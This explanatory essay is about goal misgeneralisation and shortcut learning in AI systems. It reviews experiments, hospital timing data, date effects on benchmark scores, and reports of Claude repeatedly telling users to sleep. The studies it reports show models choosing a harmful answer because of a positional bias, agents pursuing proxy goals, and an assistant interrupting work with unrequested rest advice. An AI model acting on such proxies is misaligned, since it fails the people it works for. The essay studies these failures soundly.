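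Mishra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. The small Qwen2.5-1.5B was one of the most affected. It scored 67% and chose A 33% of the time after training with shuffled answers, but scored 26% and chose A 99% of the time after the biased training. The researchers also asked the biased model a question with one harmful option and one honest one. It chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. This indicates that the model had learned to prefer a position rather than harm, though the test used only one question.

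*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* describes a more artificial experiment. Researchers trained Google's small Gemma 3 1B model to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. At first the model imitated each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always imitated Alice.

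In a variant with labels for different years, training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's results on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. These experiments show that correct rewards can strengthen a hidden dependence on a label or a date, but because the researchers put that dependence there, they do not show that it would develop naturally.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a result similar to that of *Keys and Chests*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves took it off the shortest route, but 75% of those were towards the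 key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key in 67% of runs.

The researchers had not trained the model on this game, so they could not trace its tendency to pursue keys to any training reward. The tendency might have come from text in which keys are usually worth picking up. The result shows that a language model can pursue an object that is often useful but useless in the task at hand. It is weaker evidence of goal misgeneralisation than the original experiment, in which the researchers knew exactly what the agent's training had rewarded.

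### How often does it happen?

Rohin Shah later described from memory how much work his team's examples had needed. The sphere-following agent and InstructGPT needed no adjustment. The idea behind the Gopher example also worked immediately, although the team had been looking for a task in which a model might learn to gather information for its own sake.

Monster Gridworld took much more work. The team knew from the start what error they wanted to produce. At first, the agents dodged the monsters and didn't need shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another early version, the agents moved almost at random, perhaps because there were so many apples and shields that planning a route helped little. The tree game began as a version of Monster Gridworld with continuous learning, but the agents usually didn't even learn to collect shields. The team removed the shields, and the simpler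 game worked after further adjustment. They also tried many other ideas that never produced a good enough example.

These examples are poor evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation occurs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper, since they designed many of the examples to show the error. A list of successful demonstrations doesn't show how many attempts failed to produce it. The two unplanned cases are not a random sample either, because researchers are more likely to notice and report a striking failure than an agent that behaves as intended. Shah and colleagues also label their published CoinRun videos as cherry-picked, though the scores they report are averages over 1,000 games.

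The results are still valid despite the adjustments, several of which were needed to make the agents competent. An incompetent agent cannot show goal misgeneralisation. But making the monsters faster also made shields more valuable in training, which strengthened the proxy. The experiment shows that the error can occur when a proxy is very useful throughout training, but provides little evidence about weaker proxies. In 2022, Shah agreed with a commenter that systems in unusual conditions did not usually pursue a wrong goal competently. He did not expect this to remain true as systems became more general and more capable.

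A better estimate would count failures among cases that researchers had not chosen for their results. Shah and colleagues suggest varying many features that were constant in training and recording what fraction of them lead to the error. Some later work is more systematic. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than 100 ways of training an agent, each tested in over 250 new environments. Even for a single proxy, the failure rate may vary between models. Of the ten models that Mishra and colleagues trained, Llama 3.1-8B mostly adopted the proxy, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size, mostly did not.

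## Why would training favour the clock over the user's need?

Any finite set of training cases fits more than one rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the word "grue". An object is grue if it is observed before a certain date and is green, or if it is not observed before that date and is blue. Until that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two rules predict different colours for emeralds first examined afterwards.

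A similar rule for the rest assistant would be "suggest rest to tired users until the end of 2030, and to rested users from then on". If the company trains the assistant in 2026, this rule gives the right behaviour in all 10,000 conversations, including the 200 distinguishing cases that the clock rule gets wrong. Nothing in the training data rules it out, and neither would collecting more conversations before 2031. The assistant is still very unlikely to learn this rule because of the learning procedure's *inductive bias*, which is its tendency to produce some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well.

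Goodman argued that whether grue is more complicated than green depends on the language. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before the date and otherwise green, the reverse of grue. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman thought people extend "green" to new cases because predictions using that word have succeeded before. W. V. Quine pointed instead to an innate sense of similarity, which natural selection may have adjusted to the world.

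A neural network does not start with a human sense of similarity, so a rule that seems simple to a person may not be simple for the network. If every message includes the hour as a number, the network can apply the clock rule with only a comparison or two, whereas recognising that a user is tired takes a good deal of interpretation.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues study the machine learning version of this problem, which they call *underspecification*. A training pipeline (the data, model type and learning procedure) is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. This causes trouble when those models behave differently in new conditions.

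D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simulated epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and D is how long they stay infectious on average. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from early data. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. The two forecasts match at first, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 5% in the second. When the researchers fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

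The rest assistant's training is underspecified in the same way. An assistant that follows the clock scores 98%, and so does one that follows the intended rule but misreads 2% of users. An arbitrary detail, such as the network's random starting weights, could determine which one the company gets.

### When the clock is the better guess

Training may also favour the clock for a less arbitrary reason. The assistant cannot observe tiredness directly, so it has to judge from what users write. Suppose it judges this correctly 95% of the time, while the hour matches the user's tiredness in 98% of training cases. Suppose also that half of all users are tired, and that the assistant is no more likely to misjudge users at unusual hours than at usual ones.

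Now a user writes at 23:00 and the assistant reads the message as coming from a rested person. Either the user is tired and the assistant has misread the message, or the user is rested and up late. The probabilities of this combination are

tired: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

rested: 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

The odds are 49 to 19 that the user is tired, a probability of about 72%, so the best guess is to suggest rest, as the clock rule would. The same calculation favours the clock if a user writes at noon and seems tired. The expected numbers over the 10,000 training conversations are as follows.

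| | Assistant reads the user correctly | Assistant misreads the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hour matches tiredness | 9,310 | 490 |
| Hour does not match | 190 | 10 |

The clock and the assistant's reading disagree in 680 conversations, and the clock is right in 490 of them. An assistant that always followed its own reading would score 95%, and one that always followed the clock would score 98%. The best way to combine the two is to side with the clock in every disagreement, which would also score 98%. The time-of-day habit can therefore arise even when the feedback is correct and the assistant uses the evidence as well as possible.

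More distinguishing cases would change this. If α is their share of the training data, the clock is the better guide as long as

(1 − α) × 0.05 > α × 0.95

which simplifies to α < 0.05. With 500 distinguishing cases among the 10,000 conversations, the hour and the reading would each be right in 475 disagreements. With more than 500, the assistant would do better to trust its reading. The company has only 200.

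The 5% threshold equals the rate at which the assistant misreads users. If it misread only 1% of them, 200 distinguishing cases would be enough to favour the text. But early in training it might misread 20%, and the odds in a disagreement would favour the clock by about 12 to 1. By the time the assistant could read people well, it might already have learned to rely on the clock.

These odds hold only for users like those in training. Among the night-shift workers and people in other time zones, the hour matched tiredness only 60% of the time. Their messages would be just as informative as before, so when the hour and the assistant's reading disagreed, the odds in favour of the hour would be 0.6 × 0.05 to 0.4 × 0.95, and the reading would be right about 93% of the time.

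### What the calculation assumes

If the errors were not independent, the figure of 72% would change but the threshold would not. The clock would still be the better guide overall if misreadings were more common than distinguishing cases, because conversations in which both the hour and the reading are wrong count equally against the clock and the text. Dependence could, however, make the clock the better guide at night and the text the better guide by day, for instance if the assistant misread far more people at night.

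The equal numbers of tired and rested users matter more. If only one user in ten were tired, a user who wrote at night but seemed rested would have a 22% chance of being tired, and one who wrote by day but seemed tired would have a 4% chance. The best policy would then be to suggest rest only to users who wrote at night and seemed tired. If raters minded a missed suggestion more than an unnecessary one, suggesting rest would be worthwhile at a lower chance of tiredness.

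The calculation also treats every message as equally clear. The hour changes the odds of tiredness by a factor of 49, and an average message changes them by a factor of 19. If a user wrote that she had been awake for thirty hours, the factor might be 1,000, which would outweigh the hour. If messages varied in clarity, an ideal learner would rely on the text when it was clear and on the hour when the text was vague. Its reliance on the hour would be hard to notice in a test that used only obviously exhausted people.

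The 5% of misreadings could occur because some messages do not reveal tiredness, or because the assistant has not learned to recognise it. The clock is necessary for the best possible score only in the first case.

D'Amour and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish these cases. If the clock is necessary (a structural fault, in their terms), repeated training runs should all produce an assistant that relies on it. If the pipeline is underspecified, runs that differ only in their *random seed*, the number that fixes training's random choices, may produce different faults. This test is not conclusive, though, because a strong inductive bias could lead every run to the same unnecessary proxy.

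Real networks depart from the calculation because training doesn't work out these odds. It changes the network's weights in small steps, and each step strengthens whatever already helps to earn reward. A network might also memorise some of the 200 exceptions. What it learns depends partly on how easily it can extract each kind of information from its input.

### Ease of extraction

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it. In the rest example, the hour is highly predictive and probably highly available, so we can't tell from this example alone which property matters.

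The researchers created artificial data with two features, a "core" feature that indicated the right answer 90% of the time and a less reliable "shortcut". They could make the shortcut more available by amplifying it in the input. They then compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because the two features were correlated and even an optimal classifier relied somewhat on the shortcut.

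When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. They favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive, provided it was available enough. In one set of experiments, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong in the input, and the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. This tendency was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in linear ones, which can only add up weighted inputs.

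Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for an idealised network with one hidden layer. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's availability and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For features that are right 95%, 98% and 99% of the time, μ is about 1.645, 2.054 and 2.326.

Suppose the rest assistant could read tiredness correctly 99% of the time. An ideal learner would then rely more on the text than on the hour, which is right 98% of the time. By the formula, the network would still be more sensitive to the hour if the hour were more than about 13% more available, because 2.326 / 2.054 is about 1.13. The proof uses several approximations and the network is far simpler than a language model, so the exact figure means little for real assistants. But the example shows how a network could rely more on a slightly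 less reliable proxy because it is easier to use.

The researchers found the same pattern in photographs. They trained image classifiers to distinguish kinds of birds, while controlling how often each kind appeared against its usual background. As the background became more predictive, the classifiers' accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell far more than an optimal classifier's would. Removing parts of the background or its colour made them more accurate on these birds. The background was apparently easier to use than the bird, perhaps because it filled more of the picture.

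This work builds on research into *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hermann and Andrew Lampinen, in which networks sometimes relied on a feature with a simple linear relationship to the answer even though a feature with a more complicated relationship was more predictive. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described a related effect, *gradient starvation*. Once a network can get most answers right with an easy feature, few errors remain to drive further learning, and it may never learn other useful features. An assistant that followed the clock would make errors in only 200 of the 10,000 conversations, so little in its training would push it to get better at judging what people need.

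The proxy is not always simpler to learn. If the assistant received the time as the number of seconds since 1970, it would have to divide by 86,400 and use the remainder to find the time of day. Learning to recognise the phrase "I'm exhausted" might be much easier. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have yet to agree on a formal definition of a shortcut feature, and argues that any definition has to compare one feature with another. The hour is therefore a shortcut only if tiredness is harder for the particular network to recognise.

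### What pretraining adds

Companies usually build an assistant from a language model that has already gone through *pretraining*, in which it learns from a very large collection of general text. When the company starts training it to suggest rest, the model can already represent both tiredness and the time of day. Pretraining therefore affects how available each representation is.

D'Amour and colleagues studied this with five versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. They trained each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence followed from another, which gave them 100 models. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. Their scores varied much more on tests designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence follows from another because they share many words. Models from the same pretraining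 run often performed similarly on these tests, but standard scores barely predicted which models relied on word overlap.

In another task, the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. Models from some pretraining runs relied much more on gender stereotypes about occupations than models from others. The runs used the same text and procedure, so these differences came from chance alone. Pretraining on different text could presumably produce larger differences.

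Pretraining could favour either rule in the rest assistant. A model that has read many accounts of exhausted people might recognise tiredness from the start, and so could rely on the user's text before it learned the clock rule. But people often write about being tired at night, so a model might also start out associating the two. When Mishra and colleagues used rewards to train models on problems whose correct answer was always option A, the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly continued to solve the problems. They may have done so because they could already do the mathematics well, although the experiment did not establish this.

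### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents to find out where the preference came from in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

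The researchers first noticed that lines were less available to the agent than gems. The game shrank each picture before giving it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze without this difference, where training took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They then trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the training mazes.

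Most of the agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others preferred the gem. Both groups still mostly moved through the maze competently. The training procedure was the same, but some agents appeared to pursue colour and others shape.

Neither description was quite right. The agents received the red, green and blue parts of each picture as separate grids of numbers. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green grid, and would earn the same reward either way. If it relied on the red grid, it would have trouble detecting a green line but could still find a yellow gem.

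To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and measured whether each preferred a green line or a red one. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The choice of grid therefore explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had also learned something about shape.

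The researchers then trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three grids. One of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A company that trained its assistant a few times could easily miss a fault this rare, even if it tested each version carefully. The experiment cannot show whether large models have similar outliers, and training hundreds of copies to find out would cost too much.

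One training run might lead the rest assistant to rely on the hour, while a second run on the same conversations might lead it to rely on whether users write "good evening".

### Predicting the outcome from the training history

Despite this variation, preferences can be fairly predictable on average. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports on 108 agents that learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then another. The researchers gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 pairings, with 100 attempts at each.

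Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the reverse of the original yellow gem result. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly pursued red objects. The outcome depends on the particular colours and shapes, how the game draws them, and the type of network, so there is apparently no general rule that colour is easier to learn than shape.

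Early training also had lasting effects. Agents that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agents' preference for it, and they learned less about the new one. For example, agents that went from red diamonds to red crosses valued red more and crosses much less than agents that trained only on red crosses.

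The paper proposes a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. The method gives each colour and shape a value, and the higher the total for an object's features, the more likely the agent is to go to that object. It then simulates training by moving the goal's total towards a target, and the values of more salient features change faster.

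A simplified version for the rest assistant shows why the order of training can matter. Suppose the target is 1 and the value of night rises four times as fast as the value of tiredness.

| Stage | Value of night | Value of tiredness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After training on tired users at night | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After more training on tired users by day | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The second stage teaches the assistant to respond to tiredness, but the value of night stays at 0.8 because its conversations all take place by day. A rested user at night would probably still get a suggestion. Lowering that value would require training on rested users at night, with low scores for unnecessary suggestions. If the value of night had already been 1 before the first stage, the total would have been on target from the start and the assistant would have learned nothing about tiredness.

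The researchers fitted 57 numbers, mostly describing how salient the features were and how they affected one another, to data from 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. The method correctly identified the preferred object in about 88% of pairings that were not near-ties, or 79% when the researchers disregarded attempts in which the agent reached neither object. These percentages come from the data used for fitting, but the method did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting. Its average error on those, measured as the divergence between predicted and actual choices, was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing.

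A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, with an error of 0.207. A version that used both stages but not their order had an error of 0.155, so knowing what an agent had trained on was much more useful than knowing the order of the stages. The method also made useful predictions about agents with two training stages when the researchers had fitted it only to agents with one.

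The researchers trained all these agents in the same kind of maze with the same type of network and learning algorithm, using a single random seed for each. They argue that having many similar training histories partly makes up for using only one seed per agent. The method can predict what a training history tends to produce, but it gives every agent with the same history the same prediction, so it could not have identified in advance the one agent in 512 that preferred the white gem.

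## Have real systems learned timing regularities?

In the maze experiments, researchers chose which features would accompany the goal. Real data also contain regularities that nobody planned, and many involve time, because people work, sleep and visit doctors at fairly regular hours. Hospital records provide the best evidence that a model fitted to real data will use such a regularity.

### The hour of a blood test

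In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared a laboratory test's result with the time a doctor ordered the test, to see which better predicted whether the patient would still be alive about three years later. Their data covered 669,452 patients, nearly everyone who visited two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006.

For each of 272 common kinds of test, the researchers picked one of each patient's tests at random and looked up the previous test of the same kind, if there was one. They then fitted several statistical models for each kind of test, all of which accounted for the patient's age, sex and race. Some models also used the result, including any flag marking it as abnormally high or low. Others used the hour of the day, the day of the week and, for patients with two tests, the time between them.

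The researchers had enough pairs of tests to fit these models for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of these, neither the timing nor the result improved on predictions from age, sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did. The researchers also compared the variables one at a time, with the following results.

| Best single predictor of survival | Kinds of test, using one test per patient | Kinds of test, using two tests per patient |
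|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | 104 | 47 |
| Day of the week | 14 | 7 |
| Time since the previous test | Not applicable | 76 |
| Value of the result | 106 | 56 |
| High or low flag | 20 | 12 |
| None better than age, sex and race | 4 | 12 |

When patients had one test each, the hour of the test was the best predictor almost as often as the result was. When they had two, the best predictor was most often the interval between the tests, since doctors tend to repeat a test quickly when they think a patient is ill.

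Of the patients who had a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for those with a low count and 91.4% for those with a high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at 4 am usually means that somebody was worried. The hour is therefore a proxy for the doctor's judgement, which draws on experience, the patient's complaint and a physical examination, little of which appears elsewhere in the data.

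For 211 of the 272 kinds of test, patients who had one were more likely to die than others of the same age, sex and race, whatever the result. For 22 kinds, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were less likely to die.

Early-morning tests more often involve inpatients, and the researchers found that this explained some but not all of the association with the hour. Some substances in the blood also vary naturally over the day, and the study could not separate that variation from hospital routine.

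The hour has a different role here than in the original rest example, because it often supplied information that the test result lacked. At these two hospitals, models that used both timing and result beat models that used only one of them for 127 of the 210 kinds of test, so ignoring the hour would have made predictions worse for those tests.

Such a model could still fail when hospital routines change. Suppose a hospital tests patients at 4 am only when a doctor is worried, and 85% of those patients survive. The hospital then starts taking routine blood samples at 4 am from nine times as many other patients, 95% of whom survive. Survival among all patients tested at 4 am is now 94%, but the old model still predicts 85%. Conversely, moving a worrying patient's test to the afternoon would raise the predicted chance of survival without helping the patient.

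According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), hospitals often collect samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model like theirs might be useful only at the hospitals they studied, although they did not test theirs elsewhere. Their study is strong evidence that the hour can be highly predictive in real data, but it doesn't show that any system in use has failed because it relied on the hour.

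The same regularity can mislead researchers. The 2024 review describes a daily pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body's internal clock. Later work found that at least part of the pattern arose because hospitals tested sicker patients more often. Some developers now check for such effects. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), researchers used a second model to fill in missing test results, but their prediction model still received some information about which tests doctors had ordered. They ran control analyses to measure how much this information contributed.

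### The year in a model's grammar

The text that language models learn from has a timing regularity of its own. Writers use the past tense for years before the one they are writing in, and usually the future tense for later ones. To find out what models had learned from this, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave them short openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of the next word. For each year y, they added up the probabilities of the past forms ("was" and "were") and those of the present and future forms ("is", "are" and "will"). The *associative current year* is the first year for which

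p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the associative year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The researchers also studied the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models, which are pretrained in two stages on different text. Between the first stage and the second, the associative year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The researchers also counted which tenses followed phrases like "In 2021 there" in samples of the text. The year implied by these counts rose too, from 2020 to 2024, so the models had evidently learned the regularity from their training text.

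This is a real case with much the same structure as Goodman's invented "grue". The rules "use the future tense for years after the present" and "use the future tense for years after 2023" fit text written in 2023 equally well. They differ in 2026, when the second rule still produces "In 2025 there will be", which is wrong. The training sentences could all have been correct when written, and the passage of time is enough to separate the two rules without any change to the task.

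The researchers also asked the models directly for the current year. After pretraining alone, the OLMo 2 models gave scattered answers. After further training on example conversations, they consistently answered 2023, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers shifted every year in the conversations by a fixed amount, the models' answer shifted by almost exactly that amount.

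They then tried to update both years with a *system prompt*, text that a developer places before the user's messages. The prompt gave the current year as one of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small OLMo 2 model trained on similar prompts output the right year in 94.6% of cases. Its associative year matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases and always fell within 2019–2030.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.5-9B stated the right year every time, but its associative year matched in only about 1% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest match rate, at 53.3%. These rates count only exact matches, so they may understate how far the associative year moved in some models.

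Editing the weights that link years to tenses had the opposite effect. It brought the associative year to within six years of each of the eight target years the researchers tried, but the edited models still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023.

A model can therefore state one date while its choice of words fits another. If the company asked its rest assistant for the time, the answer would be poor evidence of what its suggestions depended on. The assistant might correctly answer "ten in the morning" and still suggest rest because the conversation resembled its night-time training cases. This experiment concerned years and verb choice, though, so it doesn't show that longer answers would be wrong in the same way.

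### Scores that change with the date

A date can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with time. Some services add the current date to the system prompt without showing it to users. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with dates from throughout 2024, changing only the date. They checked that none of their multiple-choice questions depended on it. The gaps below are between a model's best date and its worst.

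| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three sets) | 2.52 points | 6.06 points (GPT-OSS-120B, on advanced science) |
| School mathematics | 7.75 points | 14.42 points (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Writing computer code | 4.81 points | 7.32 points (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B) |

Translation scores also changed, by up to 2.84 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Machine translation researchers often report improvements of less than a point. The effect also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose scores varied by up to 4 points over a week in December 2025. The two runs of GPT-5.1 for each date and set of questions always gave matching scores, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the effect.

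The gaps in the table make the typical effect look larger than it is because they compare the best and worst dates in a whole year. Those two will be far apart even if most dates make little difference. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 2.11 points, but the standard deviation of its scores was only 0.78% of their average, or less than one point.

The researchers found no consistent pattern in which dates raised or lowered accuracy. They calculated the correlation between date and accuracy for each model and set of multiple-choice questions, and the median was 0.02. If a model worked less hard in December, as some users have claimed of ChatGPT, its scores on different sets of questions should fall together that month. But a date moved a model's scores on two sets in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. Two models' scores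 on the same questions moved together no more often. These comparisons covered only multiple-choice questions, so they don't rule out a seasonal pattern in longer work such as programming.

The date seems to act as a small, arbitrary disturbance. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU varied about as much across six wordings of the system prompt as it did across dates. When the researchers asked this model to reason step by step, the date affected the first words of its reasoning, and the differences grew as it continued. Adding five worked examples to the prompt hardly reduced the date's effect in the nine models.

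This makes a real timing habit harder to identify. If the company's rest assistant made a few more suggestions in a test at 23:00 than in one at 14:00, the difference might be a disturbance of the same sort. The clock rule would produce more suggestions at every hour after 22:00, however the company worded the prompt, whereas an arbitrary disturbance would increase them at some hours and reduce them at others.

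### Claude's sleep reminders

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's assistant, Claude, kept telling people to go to bed, which appeared to be the same habit as the invented assistant's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, reports that hundreds of people had described this on Reddit over several months. Some messages only told the user to get some rest, while others were more personal. One user got the advice three times in one night. Some people found the reminders thoughtful and others found them annoying, partly because Claude often got the time wrong. One user wrote that at around 8:30 in the morning, Claude would often suggest getting some rest and continuing "in the morning".

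An article in IBM's Think newsletter (IBM, 2026) describes reminders that interrupted programming and work on business strategy. An article reposted on longform.social, a weak source, dates the habit to March or earlier and mentions models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The Reddit reports are not a representative sample, because people are more likely to post about a reminder at breakfast than about one at midnight, and hardly anyone posts about a conversation in which Claude never mentioned sleep. Nobody can calculate from these reports how often the reminders occurred or how many were wrong.

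Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, replied in a post that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Exame's *O Claude manda você dormir* (2026) dates the post to 11 May. According to IBM, he added that Claude sometimes told him during the day to go to sleep, so the reminders were not tied to a timestamp.

An assistant that followed the clock rule and had the correct time would suggest rest at 23:00 but not at 8:30. If its clock were set to the wrong time zone, it would make mistakes, but a user who stayed in one place would always get them during the same part of the day. Claude may have been responding to other signs of lateness instead of the clock. For example, a user might mention going to bed, stop writing, and return to the same conversation at 8:30. Unless the messages carried times, the text would not show that a night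 had passed.

Conversation length is another possible trigger for the reminders. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Explains Claude's 'Go To Bed' Messages As Quirky AI Trait* (2026), they tended to follow long chats. Suppose an assistant suggests rest in every conversation of more than 100 messages, and 70% of those conversations reach that length at night. Then 70% of its reminders will seem well timed, even though the hour doesn't affect them. The other 30% will arrive in the daytime and look like mistakes about the time.

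Users also suspected Anthropic of acting deliberately, either to protect their wellbeing or to save computing power by shortening conversations. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers both theories unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it. That argument is weak, since Claude processes the current conversation, and its length is a rough measure of use. But Anthropic had just agreed a deal for more computing capacity, which makes the computing-power theory less likely, and McAllister's hope of fixing the behaviour is evidence against both theories.

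The reminders could still be an unintended result of training Claude to care about wellbeing. In Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks it to pay attention to users' wellbeing and not to encourage excessive use. If the training conversations that called for concern were usually long, Claude might have learned to express concern whenever a conversation was long. This would be goal misgeneralisation, unless raters had given high scores to unnecessary reminders because the reminders sounded kind. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, if either did, without the training records.

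Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude might be repeating phrases from its training text, which contains a lot about people's need for sleep. That may well explain the wording, but it is a weaker explanation of why Claude in particular had the habit, since other companies' models presumably learn from similar text.

Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research company called Mind Simulation Lab, suggested that a hidden instruction in the system prompt might be causing the reminders. People can partly check this, because Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer chat apps, though not for its programming tool, Claude Code (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). Anthropic changed the chat prompt when it released Opus 4.7 in April (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system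 prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). If users were already seeing the reminders in March, a sentence added in April cannot have started them.

Derikiants also suggested that Claude might produce closing phrases such as "good night" when a conversation approaches the maximum length it can process. This fits the reports of reminders after long chats, but not necessarily any that came early in a conversation. One Reddit user claimed that Claude wanted a new chat because it realised it would soon make mistakes, and was too polite to admit it. The reports give no reason to assume such a motive, since a learned link between long conversations and farewells would produce the same messages.

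Repeated reminders don't show that Claude had a goal of getting people to sleep, because a simple reflex would also produce them. The published examples mostly show the same advice in different words.

Anthropic has apparently not published a cause or announced a fix for the sleep reminders, whereas OpenAI explained in April 2026 why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. Newer models might stop giving the reminders without anyone correcting what they learned. In *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt*, Breunig (2026) describes an instruction that Anthropic added to the prompt to stop the model from overusing the word "honestly". He suggests that the habit was either hard to train out or noticed too late. A similar instruction about sleep could suppress the reminders in the chat app, but the habit might remain where developers use the model without that prompt.

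### The tank detector

The best-known story about this kind of error is also the least well documented. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to detect tanks hidden among trees. The network did very well on photographs that the researchers had held back for testing, but it failed on new ones. Somebody then noticed that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without tanks from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In other versions, the two sets came from different times of day, and the network had learned to recognise the light.

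Details such as the date, the country and the number of photographs also change from one account to the next. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many of these accounts in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and could not trace any of them to a documented experiment with this outcome. The story may have started as an objection from an audience member. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about tank recognition in the 1960s and commenting that the network might only be telling a sunny day from a cloudy one.

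The tank story is technically plausible. The network that learned where stars and moons appeared in its pictures made the same type of mistake, as did the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals. Those two are better examples to cite because researchers published their methods and results, whereas nobody has produced the tank photographs, the network trained on them or a report of the failed test.

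## What happens when a behaviour is trained in only one format or setting?

Every training case has a format and a setting as well as a time of day. It might be a chat message or one step in a longer task, and it might include a system prompt that gives the assistant a personality. If the format and setting never vary, the training data cannot show how widely the behaviour should apply.

Suppose the company trains its rest assistant only in a chat app. The rules "suggest rest to tired users" and "suggest rest to tired users in the chat app" fit the training cases equally well. If the assistant learns the second rule, it may not apply the wanted behaviour in other settings. For example, if the company then lets it manage calendars, it might book a 6 am meeting for someone who has just worked through the night.

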